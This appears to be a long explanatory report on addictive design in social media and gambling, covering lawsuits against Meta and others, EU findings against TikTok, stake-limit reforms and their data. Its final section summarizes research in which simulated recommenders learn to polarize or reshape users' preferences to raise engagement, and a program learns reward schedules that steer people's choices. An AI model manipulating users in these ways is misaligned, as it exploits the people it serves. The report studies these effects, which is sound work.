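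The exhibits listed by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) include a message exchange from September 2020 in which employees compared Instagram to drugs and slot machines. One called it "a drug", and the reply began with "Lol" and included "We're basically pushers". The exchange shows that the comparison had occurred to people inside the company, but it is poor evidence about users, because employees might joke like this about any very popular product.

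Another exhibit describes teenagers' overuse of Instagram as "a compulsive behaviour that they know is negative but feel powerless to resist". That is close to the definition of compulsion, and much harder to dismiss as a joke. The exhibit doesn't give the share of teenagers who feel this way. But if an app had 100 million teenage users and 2% were at risk of addiction, as in Anderson and Wood's survey of adults, two million teenagers would be at risk. Staff could therefore be right to worry even if researchers are right that most users are not addicted.

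In February 2018 slides on autoplay, YouTube staff concluded that the feature "could be potentially disrupting sleep patterns" and that limiting it at night could save sleep. This shows that staff had identified a risk and a simple way to reduce it, so a court can reasonably ask what the company did next. The slides don't show how much sleep users lose because of autoplay.

Plaintiffs' lawyers showed more documents at a hearing in Los Angeles in October 2025, over repeated objections from the companies. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* describes TikTok documents about a "slot machine effect" that reduces users' control and Snap documents that connect streaks with compulsive use. The phrase "slot machine effect" could come from an internal experiment or just from newspapers. The connection between streaks and compulsive use is also hard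 to interpret, because heavy users would have longer streaks even if streaks had no effect on their use.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing harm to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman. She said that a childhood addiction to social media had made her mental health problems worse. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too.

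Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is too complex to be "linked to a single app". That doesn't quite rebut the verdict, since a substantial factor need not be the only one. But the verdict is weak evidence about any particular feature, because the jury had to decide what was more likely than not for one person, and nobody could test how Kaley's childhood would have gone without autoplay.

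Her lawyers also had a legal reason to emphasize design. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online companies from liability for what other people post, so the lawyers focused on endless scrolling and autoplay. During the trial, the companies repeatedly objected that the questions were straying into content. Content also affects how long people scroll, since few would spend hours on posts that bored them. If people scroll longer through the same posts in an endless feed than in one with a stopping point, the design has an effect of its own, but a trial about one person can't measure that effect.

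People who left Facebook for six weeks felt only slightly better on average. This doesn't contradict the verdict either, because Facebook could still seriously harm a few people.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. In May, all four companies agreed to settle a school district's test case due for trial in June, according to *In re*, Law360's page on the federal litigation.

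On 10 August, a federal appeals court ruled against Meta and TikTok, which had argued that Section 230 gave them immunity. CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* reports that thousands of lawsuits can now go ahead. The plaintiffs still have to prove their cases.

### What Meta agreed to change

Later in August, Meta settled with 47 states, shortly after a trial had begun in Oakland, California. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started testifying and defended the company's record on child safety. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the deal cut the trial short before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was expected to testify. The states said Meta knew its products contributed to social media addiction, Lecher (2026) reports in *Meta to pay $17 billion*.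 Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Meta's $17 billion teen social media settlement includes about $5 billion that Meta will owe only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on similar obligations. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the guaranteed part at $12 billion, or about 22 days of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta might have agreed to pay that much even if it expected to win in court. For example, if it thought it had a 75% chance of winning but would owe more than $48 billion if it lost, paying $12 billion would have been cheaper on average. The payment is therefore weak evidence of whether Instagram is addictive.

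Meta must limit teenagers' daily time and their access at night, hide like counts from them by default and let them switch to a chronological feed. If its rivals accept similar rules, Meta must lengthen the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. That condition makes some sense, because people who left Instagram in the deactivation experiment spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and teenagers locked out of Instagram at night might switch to TikTok.

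Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, criticized the settlement for not covering infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, who runs the campaign group Tech Justice Law, said the settlement relies too much on parental controls and too little on changing the algorithms that keep children on the apps.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and can report concerns to the states. The auditor could in principle use the data to find out which changes reduce use that teenagers regret. But if Meta introduces everything at once, the auditor won't be able to tell whether the time limit, the hidden likes or the quieter nights caused a fall in use. The states may also have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute. In that case, parents and outside researchers would learn little from them.

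### The European case against TikTok

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, can act if TikTok assessed a risk badly or did too little to reduce it. The Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok has made any particular person addicted.

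In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached EU law. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok constantly "rewards" users with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts their brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations.

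This reasoning combines two different explanations. An urge to scroll is a form of wanting, whereas autopilot sounds more like habit. A reminder might stop someone who is scrolling absent-mindedly, but someone with a strong urge can dismiss it and carry on. In an expert report in the American litigation, Christakis (2026) similarly separates addiction from habit and says problematic use can be habitual, compulsive or addictive. The Commission is also cautious in its scientific claim, saying only that such design "may lead to compulsive behaviour".

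The Commission's criticism of TikTok's risk assessment is easier to defend. It said TikTok had disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. Neither measure proves compulsion, but a company looking for compulsive users would normally consider both. The Commission also found TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss.

TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them, according to Euronews (2026). TikTok also argued that no single approach suits everyone. Officials told RTÉ that the company had nevertheless cooperated and offered ideas of its own. The findings are preliminary, so TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

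The Commission's demands overlap with Meta's settlement but go further on the design of the feed. The table includes its later findings from November.

| Feature | Meta's settlement, for teenagers | What the Commission wants from TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | No change | Disable it over time |
| Breaks and limits | A cap on daily time, and prompts to pause | Screen-time breaks that work, including at night |
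| Recommendations | Option of a chronological feed | Rely on what users explicitly say they want |
| Notifications | Limits at night | Named as an addictive feature |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | – |

### The November finding on the feed itself

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding about TikTok's main feed, "For You". The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission argues that this can harm viewers, especially young or vulnerable ones, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based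 recommendations.

Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they were concerned about repetition. Watching hundreds of videos in a row about what someone eats in a day might be harmful, even though a single one may be harmless. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

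Officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which is understandable but prevents outsiders from checking the results. Independent work is at least consistent with their finding that users lack control. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited the feed in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t For You* and found that unwanted topics often came back once accounts stopped signalling dislike.

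The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch. The distinction between wanting and liking helps explain why, since someone may watch a distressing video to the end without enjoying it or wanting another. But stated preferences have problems too, because people might ask for documentaries and then skip them.

Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok may have better evidence than the Commission. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, cited by Martin, the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old boy who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos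 about sadness and suicide.

No one can tell from his death whether the changes would have saved him. But if TikTok assigned users to the control group at random, it could compare how much harmful material the two groups saw and how they fared. The trial also raises the ethical question of how long a company should withhold a safety feature that it has reason to think works.

### New rules and the free-speech objection

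The Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November. It would ban loot boxes for minors and let people turn off addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). An off switch suits both people who enjoy autoplay and those who don't, but it may do little for someone who turns autoplay off in the morning and back on at midnight. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were harder to get around because changes took effect only the next day.

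EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes other parts of the proposal. Traders would not be allowed to design interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Games would have to show the real-money value of items priced in a paid virtual currency, and disable such currencies for minors unless a parent agreed.

A separate enforcement reform could bring fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*). The games industry has protested because the Act would regulate the core of the free-to-play business (Steininger, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced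 in September, would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

Free-speech critics object that a company's choice of which posts to show expresses a judgement, as a newspaper editor's does. EU officials deny that their case against TikTok is censorship and say that the Digital Services Act "is not a content law". That defence is most convincing for infinite scroll, since a stopping point after 100 videos would apply regardless of the videos' content. It is less convincing for the November finding, which depends on that content, even though the Commission is not asking TikTok to remove the videos.

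American courts are considering the same objection to California's SB 976, a 2024 law that bars companies from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law broadly treats a feed as addictive if it uses information about the user to select or rank posts, so nobody has to show that a particular feed is hard to stop using. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued on free-speech grounds. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block the feed restrictions while the case continued, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Less than a year later, Meta agreed to hide them in its settlement with the states.

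## Trials of stake limits, slower spins and compulsory loss limits

Governments have often changed gambling machines by law, which lets researchers study how people gamble with their own money afterwards. But governments rarely change one feature at a time, and they hardly ever leave a random group of gamblers on the old machines for comparison.

### Modified machines in Sydney

In 2000, a regulator in New South Wales proposed cutting the maximum bet on slot machines from $10 to $1, slowing each game from 3.5 seconds to 5, and making the machines refuse $50 and $100 notes. The gaming industry paid researchers at the University of Sydney to test these changes. *Structural Changes to Electronic Gaming Machines as Effective Harm Minimization Strategies* (Sharpe, Walker and colleagues, 2005) describes how a manufacturer modified machines of one popular kind to cover every combination of the three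 changes. The researchers put the machines in 11 hotels and clubs, mostly in Sydney, and watched people play. The table compares machines with and without each change, using the 210 people who played at least two of the test machines.

| Change | Time on the machine | Number of bets | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 maximum bet | 4.6 minutes less | 11.7 fewer | $5.19 less |
| 5-second games | 2.7 minutes more | 6.7 more | $2.32 less |
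| No notes above $20 | 1.5 minutes less | 0.6 fewer | $4.58 less |

Only the differences for the $1 maximum bet were statistically significant. Sharpe and colleagues concluded that this limit was the only change likely to help problem gamblers, though they had too few problem gamblers to test this directly. The average loss was lower by almost as much on machines that refused large notes, so the trial doesn't establish that limiting bets works better than limiting notes.

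The result for the bet limit is also strange, because only 3.5% of players on standard machines routinely bet more than $1. If the limit affected only them, each would have had to cut their play by more than two hours to lower the average by 4.6 minutes, but the average player gambled for only 31 minutes in total. In their report to the industry, *The Assessment of the Impact of the Reconfiguration on Electronic Gaming Machines*, Blaszczynski, Sharpe and Walker (2001) offer another explanation, that players may have thought the machine was broken because the buttons for larger bets were still there but did nothing.

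Slower games may have had little effect because most people already played slowly. The average player made 211 bets in those 31 minutes, or about one every nine seconds, and only about 12% averaged less than five seconds per bet. Blaszczynski and colleagues interviewed 15 problem gamblers, whose comments suggested they would partly adjust to slower games by playing longer.

The results seem different in the machines' own records. Blaszczynski and colleagues compared side-by-side pairs of identical machines over two weeks, modifying one machine in each pair in the second week.

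| Change | Difference in money inserted | Difference in money lost, ignoring big wins |
|---|---|---|
| $1 maximum bet | −38% | −58% |
| 5-second games | −24% | −35% |
| No notes above $20 | −49% | −36% |
| All three | −35% | −46% |

All these differences were statistically significant, but making all three changes had no more effect than making one. This suggests that many players avoided the modified machine and used the one next to it. Suppose two machines would each have taken $400, and players move $85 of that from one to the other. One now takes $315, which is 35% less than the other's $485, although nobody is gambling any less. Some players may have cut back as well, since two hotels left the observational study early, mainly because they were worried about losing revenue.

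### Fixed-odds betting terminals

In April 2019, Britain made a much bigger cut, lowering the maximum stake to £2 on fixed-odds betting terminals, machines in betting shops that offer roulette and similar games. Customers had been able to stake £100 every 20 seconds, while the limit on the next most popular machines was £2, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2* (2018). Roulette with a single zero has a house edge of 2.7%, and a game every 20 seconds makes 180 games an hour.

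Expected loss at the old maximum = £100 × 0.027 × 180 = £486 an hour

Expected loss at the new maximum = £2 × 0.027 × 180 = £9.72 an hour

That cut the most a player can expect to lose in an hour by 98%. Total losses fell by less because most players had not been staking £100 a spin. According to GambleAware, the Gambling Commission once noted that about 6% of sessions ended with a loss of more than £100.

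The Christian Institute's *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically* cites official figures showing that losses fell from over £1.1 billion in the year before the stake cut to £624 million in the year to September 2019. That is a drop of about 43%, but the cut was in force for only half of the second year, so its real effect was probably much larger. If players lost about £550 million in the six months before the cut, half the previous year's total, they lost only about £74 million in the six months after it, a drop of 87%. This estimate is rough because losses vary over the year.

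The figures cover only the games that used to allow £100 stakes. Customers could switch to slot games with a £2 limit on the same terminals, or gamble online. Zarb-Cousin (2020), who had campaigned for the cut, wrote that bookmakers were moving shop customers to more profitable online gambling. If so, total gambling losses fell by less than losses on the terminals did.

The University of Birmingham credits the cut with reducing harm as well as revenue. That is plausible, because a player losing at the average rate can no longer lose hundreds of pounds an hour on these machines. But revenue doesn't measure how many people stopped having gambling problems, or how many continued to have them elsewhere.

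Bookmakers had warned that the cut would put 4,500 shops and 20,000 jobs at risk (Zarb-Cousin, *Bookies’ warnings to government exposed as false*). The number of betting shops fell from 8,320 to 7,681 in the year to March 2020, and had reached 5,510 by 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission*). Even if the stake cut, rather than the pandemic or the growth of online gambling, caused all these closures, it closed far fewer than 4,500 shops.

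### Slower online slots without autoplay

In October 2021, the Gambling Commission introduced several rules for online slots at once. Each spin had to last at least 2.5 seconds. Companies could no longer offer autoplay, let players stop the reels early, or celebrate a payout no bigger than the stake. They also had to show players how long they had been playing and how much they had won or lost. The Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compared a sample of companies in the six months before and after the rules.

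| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins over six months | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Average spins per session | 182 | 155 |
| Spins with stakes above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing over £200 in a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Accounts losing over £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

*Average spins per session calculated from the other figures.*

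The Gambling Commission concluded that play had become less intense. The share of sessions lasting over an hour fell, but the total number of sessions grew so much that the number of these long sessions rose by about 6%. Shorter sessions also don't necessarily mean that a person gambles less, because someone who logs out halfway through 80 minutes of play and then comes back has two short sessions instead of one long one.

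Monthly losses per account are a better measure because they include every session a customer has with that company. They hardly changed, except that the share of accounts losing more than £1,000 fell by about a tenth. The Gambling Commission found no sizeable switch to other gambling products, and revenue from slots kept rising.

It is hard to say how much the rules contributed to these changes. The Gambling Commission notes that many companies had already made similar changes to their games voluntarily, so the figures from before October 2021 include some games that were already slower. This would make the rules look less effective than they were. But some companies had also lowered their maximum stakes and started contacting more customers about safer gambling, which could make the rules look more effective than they were.

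In surveys, players' ability to stick to their planned playing time did not change significantly, and there was no sign that they enjoyed the games less. If speed, autoplay and disguised losses often made people play longer than they meant to, removing them should have helped. However, the surveys asked about the past 12 months, so some people were describing play from before the rules, and many players had never played faster than the new limit. The Gambling Commission could not assess whether the rules reduced problem gambling.

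Some of the rules' effects may also have partly cancelled out. In the Swedish experiment, offering autoplay probably increased gambling, so banning it may have reduced losses. Players in some laboratory studies enjoyed slower games less, but players may enjoy a slower game without misleading celebrations as much as a faster game with them. The British data can't separate these effects because all the rules took effect for every company in the same month.

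### Limits on online stakes

Britain had no legal maximum stake for online slots until April 2025, when it set one at £5 a spin. A £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 followed in May. According to government figures in Harris Hagan's *White Paper Series*, about 20% of customers staked more than £5 on a spin at least once a year, but these spins made up only 0.6% of the total.

The stake limits for online slots allow much bigger losses than the limit on betting terminals. At the fastest legal speed and a 94% return, an online slots player staking £5 a spin loses an average of £432 an hour, about 44 times as much as someone playing roulette on a betting terminal at £2 a spin. At £2 a spin, the slots player loses an average of £172.80 an hour, because online slots are eight times as fast as terminal roulette and have more than twice the house edge.

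The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares the first three months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, just before the limits began.

| Online slots, January to March 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Revenue | +12% |
| Spins | +7% |
| Active accounts per month | +6% |
| Sessions | +18% |
| Revenue per session | −5% |
| Revenue per active account | about +6% |
| Revenue per spin | about +5% |

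*Last two rows calculated from the others.*

The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* had defined success partly as a smaller average loss per session among people at risk of harm. The average loss per session fell across all players, but people had more sessions, so the average loss per account rose. The session figures are unreliable because some companies changed how they measured session length.

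A limit on stakes should, if anything, reduce the average loss per spin. The average may have risen because other players increased their stakes, or because people chose games with a lower return. Revenue might have risen even faster without the limits, so the figures don't show that the limits failed. Revenue had already been growing, and the limits affected a tiny share of spins.

The new limits did not apply to online betting on real events, where revenue rose by only 1% over the same period. Slots were much more likely to be growing faster than betting for other reasons than because of the stake limits, so betting is a poor comparison group. Using it as one would imply that the limits increased revenue from slots by about 11 percentage points.

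Some slots players may have moved to arcades, where machine revenue rose by 10.7% to £800.1 million in the year to March 2026 (Evans, 2026, *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn*). But revenue from online casino games, which include slots, rose faster that year, by 14.8% to £5.7 billion (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*). There was clearly no mass move away from online casinos, though a small group of heavy gamblers could have left.

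The age limit offers a much better test. Customers can stake at most £2 until they turn 25, and £5 after that. Companies could compare customers' total losses in the months before and after their 25th birthday, and check that there was no similar change at 24 or 26. People don't suddenly become richer or more interested in gambling at 25, so a jump in losses would probably be due to the higher limit. The test would measure only the effect of a £5 limit compared with a £2 one, and only for young adults.

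The National Centre for Social Research has been evaluating the limits with surveys, interviews and company data. According to Sutcliffe's *Evaluation update* (2026), the Gambling Commission plans to publish a report by the end of 2026.

### Banknotes and Norway's slot machines

Norway banned slot machines nationwide from accepting banknotes, so players could not just move to the next machine as they could in Sydney. Hansen and Rossow surveyed about 60,000 adolescents to study the ban's effects. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* reports that adolescents played slot machines 20% less often after the ban, and the share who played frequently fell by 26%. They gambled 10% less often overall, so they did not fully replace slot machines with other gambling. The proportion with gambling problems fell by 20%.

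This is stronger evidence for limiting access to cash than the Sydney trial, where machines still took $20 notes and players could change larger notes at the venue. But Hansen and Rossow had no comparison group of adolescents living under the old rules, so other changes in Norway might explain part of the drop. Adolescents also have less money than most adults, which might make them easier to discourage.

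Evidence from Australia's Northern Territory supports the same conclusion. Losses rose significantly after the territory allowed machines in pubs and clubs to accept notes, with up to $1,000 loaded at a time. *Evaluating changes in electronic gambling machine policy on user losses* attributes the increase to the note acceptors. The effect was clearest in venues that already had as many machines as the law allowed. But these venues also had the most money to replace old machines, so newer games might have contributed to the rise.

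Norway removed its slot machines altogether in 2007. The state gambling company later introduced new machines that require a personal card and enforce loss limits. Removing every machine prevents people from moving to an unmodified one, though they can still gamble online or in other ways. It also removes all the machines' features at once, so researchers can't separate the effect of unpredictable rewards from that of speed, near-misses or having a machine in the local shop.

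Comparing Norway before the ban on notes with Norway after the new machines arrived would combine the effects of even more changes. The old machines stopped accepting notes, then they were removed, and later different machines with limits replaced them. Figures on people seeking help would be even harder to interpret, because a person may have a gambling problem for years before calling a helpline. Some people who called in 2008 might have developed their problem on machines that had already been removed.

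### Voluntary and compulsory limits

A slower game or a lower stake reduces how fast people can lose money, but they can still lose as much by playing longer. A loss limit stops play once they have lost a certain amount. It is a form of precommitment because the player, the company or the government sets it before play begins.

Precommitment systems differ in what they make compulsory. The Australian state of Victoria has required machines to offer players a way to set limits since 2015, but made setting one voluntary. The Canadian province of Nova Scotia required players to use a card from 2012 but let them decide whether to set a limit, and dropped the system in 2014. Finland has required people to identify themselves on gambling machines since 2021, so its state company can apply a person's limit across machines. Tasmania announced a compulsory card with default loss limits in 2022, then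 put the plan on hold in 2024.

A voluntary limit may do little to reduce total losses if the people who lose the most don't use it. Suppose 5% of customers, who gamble an average amount, set a limit that reduces their losses by 20%. Total losses would fall by only 1%. If a compulsory limit instead reduced losses by 20% among the 5% of customers who stake the most, total losses would fall by about 13%, because that group provided about two-thirds of revenue on British gambling sites.

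Studies of people who choose voluntary limits can easily overestimate the benefit of those limits, because these people may already have decided to cut down. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing whom to offer limits, as Allcott and colleagues did in their phone experiment.

Another weakness of compulsory limits is that one limit has to suit everyone. Norway's general cap of about €1,700 a month lets most people gamble as they like. But RTM, who sued Sky Betting, lost an average of about £375 a month, so a cap that high would usually not have stopped him. A cap low enough to protect people like him would also restrict many people who can afford to lose more.

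A limit also has to cover all the places where someone gambles. If five companies each let a customer lose £500 a month, the customer can lose £2,500 a month. Norway and Finland could apply limits more easily than Britain because each had a state company running its machines, though people can still gamble on foreign websites.

Compulsory cards may have side effects too, especially if players no longer use cash. Deloitte's *Social and Economic Impact of Electronic Gaming Machine (EGM) Reform* (2025), a study of Tasmania, separately estimated the effects of cashless play without protections, default compulsory limits, and switching to other gambling. Separating them makes sense because cashless play might make money easier to spend, as bill acceptors seem to have done for some of Schüll's gamblers, while a limit reduces how much people can lose. Estimates made before a reform can't replace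 records of what players do afterwards.

### Separating the effects of different rules

Long-term trends are especially poor evidence about the effects of individual machine features. Machine losses in Victoria were falling in the decade to 2018, though machines in pubs and clubs still accounted for nearly half of the $5.46 billion that gamblers lost in 2018–19. *Gambling in Victoria* describes several measures introduced in pubs and clubs over that decade. The state had also capped the number of machines at 30,000 since 1997, so the number per adult fell as the population grew. The falling losses might reflect the new measures, fewer machines per adult, or growing interest in other kinds of gambling.

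The evidence is better for limits on how much money people can put into a machine or stake on a game than for rules about speed, sounds or autoplay. This may be partly because the money limits were stricter. Britain cut the maximum stake on betting terminals by 98%, whereas the Sydney trial lengthened games from 3.5 seconds to 5 when most people already took longer than that. None of these reforms tested near-misses or unpredictable payouts separately, so they provide little evidence of how much those features contribute to compulsive gambling.

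Limiting every bet to £2 would reduce losses even if people gambled for just as long and wanted to just as much, so the success of a stake limit doesn't show that high stakes make people gamble compulsively. To find out whether a rule reduces compulsion, researchers would need to ask the same people before and after it takes effect whether they can stop when they want to, and record all their gambling, wherever it happens.

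Britain will change its rules for new machines again in June 2027. New machines in several categories, including those in betting shops, must then have time and loss limits and show players how much they have won or lost overall. They must not let players speed up or cut short the spins, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*. Existing machines are exempt, so some venues will probably have both kinds, and players who dislike the new ones can use the old ones, as they could in Sydney.

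Sharpe and colleagues suggested changing every machine in one venue and comparing it with a similar venue where nothing has changed. With hundreds of venues, a regulator could randomly choose which ones change first. Some could get only the loss limits, others only the slower spins, and others both. Player cards that work in every venue would show whether people gambled less or just moved to a nearby betting shop.

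## Simulations and live systems that optimize engagement

A designer sets a slot machine's speed and stakes, and they stay the same until someone changes them, so a regulator can limit them. An engagement optimizer keeps changing what it shows users as it collects data about them. In theory, it could arrive at one of Skinner's reinforcement schedules even if nobody at the company knew about them. Whether this happens in practice depends on what the system controls and what it measures.

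### What an optimizer could discover

Software could arrive at an addictive tactic by selecting a feature that people designed, learning when to deliver rewards, or creating something new. Each would require different evidence to demonstrate.

| What the system does | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Selects | Sends whichever of ten reminders brings most people back | A record of the options and how each one did |
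| Schedules | Spaces good videos among dull ones | It holds back videos it expects a user to like, and use falls when the order is shuffled |
| Invents | Writes a reply that makes a user feel guilty for leaving | The tactic appears after training for engagement, but not after similar training for another goal |

Companies already routinely use tests to select what they show users, as Duolingo does with streaks and Harrah's with offers. It is harder to prove that a system schedules rewards. If shuffling a feed reduced use, the reason might only be that the system had been putting the best videos first. Researchers would also need to show that the system was holding good videos back.

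Even then, the tactic might only make an app more enjoyable, so they would need separate evidence of compulsion.

### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform can harm its users even if its operators only want to make them happy. This happens when the operators assume that people want whatever they spend time on.

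In the model by Kleinberg and his colleagues, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of a user who views items one at a time. With probability *p*, an item hooks the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self can decide to leave. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self while it remains interested, which it does after each item with probability *q*. To view an item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The researchers measure welfare by what the reflective self gains.

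Average items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items viewed while the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the extra items viewed after that. Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The user then views ten worthwhile items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows how the results change as the content becomes harder to put down but no more valuable.

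| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the user would lose more from a visit than they would gain, so they stay away. If a platform raised *p* in small steps, sessions would get longer until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the content that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

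Longer sessions can also be good for users. If *p* were 0 and the platform found content that kept the reflective self interested for longer, raising *q* to about 0.933, sessions would again average 15 items, but welfare would be 7.5. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by session length alone.

Content that is harder to put down may also be more valuable. Suppose *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. Welfare then rises with session length until it peaks at 6, when *p* is 0.5 and the user views 11 items. Longer sessions reduce welfare, which is back to zero when session length peaks at about 18.6 items, with *p* at about 0.9.

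Welfare never falls below zero in the model because users correctly predict how a visit will turn out and can stay away. Someone who underestimates *p* could keep visiting even if visits left them worse off, and so could the students who used TikTok mainly because everyone else did. The model also leaves out how past use can increase later craving, so it describes overuse better than addiction.

It gives a platform no reason to copy a slot machine's payouts, either. An engaging item prolongs the session and a dull one gives the user a chance to leave, so the platform gains by removing dull items. By contrast, the online slots players whom Newall and colleagues studied quit more often after wins than after losses. Spacing out the good posts might prolong sessions if people scroll past a dull post in the hope of a better one, but it would shorten them if people leave instead.

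### Simulated recommenders that change their users

A recommender can also raise engagement by changing what its users like. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps, can favor recommendations that lose a click now but lead to more clicks later. Training a recommender only to predict the next click does not favor this tradeoff.

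In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender of political posts. It learned to polarize its users' views because polarized users clicked more later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) also found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement could push simulated users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. They reduced the problem by penalizing the recommender for preference shifts they considered unsafe.

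Training a recommender only on immediate results may not stop it from changing its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) added an outer process that compared several simulated recommenders and repeatedly copied the more successful ones. This process could favour recommenders that did well by changing their users, even though each one learned only from immediate rewards. A company might do something similar by accident if it trained its recommenders on clicks but kept whichever version had the most users after six months.

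These simulations show that the incentive can exist, but the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users change. Real people may be harder to influence. A change in taste is also not a compulsion, since someone who has learned to like football videos may simply enjoy them.

*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) modelled overuse more directly. Its recommender chose between four kinds of content and learned which kinds simulated users accepted. The users also learned, through a mixture of habit and planning, and prolonged use could have harmful after-effects. The recommender found the content that users responded to most, and it could draw them into overuse. Users who relied more on planning were less likely to get stuck in overuse, but more users got stuck when the researchers hid the healthy state from them.

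However, Bolis and colleagues counted a simulated user as addicted if it did not follow the best possible strategy. That definition would also cover ordinary inefficient habits, such as always taking a slow route to work. The researchers also gave the recommender the harmful option, so it selected a tactic rather than inventing one.

### A program that learned when to reward people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides the best evidence that a machine can discover a reward schedule. Participants chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. After each choice, they saw a smiley face if they had won a cent and a sad face if they had won nothing.

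Before each choice, a program set which squares would pay. It was designed to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just assign more to the target. But players saw only the result for the square they chose, so they missed any reward on the other.

Because training the program on people would have taken too long, Dezfouli and his colleagues trained a neural network to imitate human players, using the choices of 484 people from an earlier experiment. The program then practised against this network and earned a point each time the network chose the target. When 157 new people played against the trained program, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the network.

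Simulated games showed how the program did this. In one, it began by rewarding the target every time. Once the player had settled on the target, the program rewarded it only some of the time and assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. If the player strayed, the program briefly rewarded the target more often. Against a player who tended to alternate, it waited until they had tried the other square without winning, then put a reward on that square just as they were about to switch back to the target.

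Nobody had told the program to use intermittent reinforcement. It skipped some rewards because it had only 25 to give for the target, and skipping saved them for later without losing the player. A casino also has to ration its payouts, but a video platform with more good videos than anyone could watch has much less need to.

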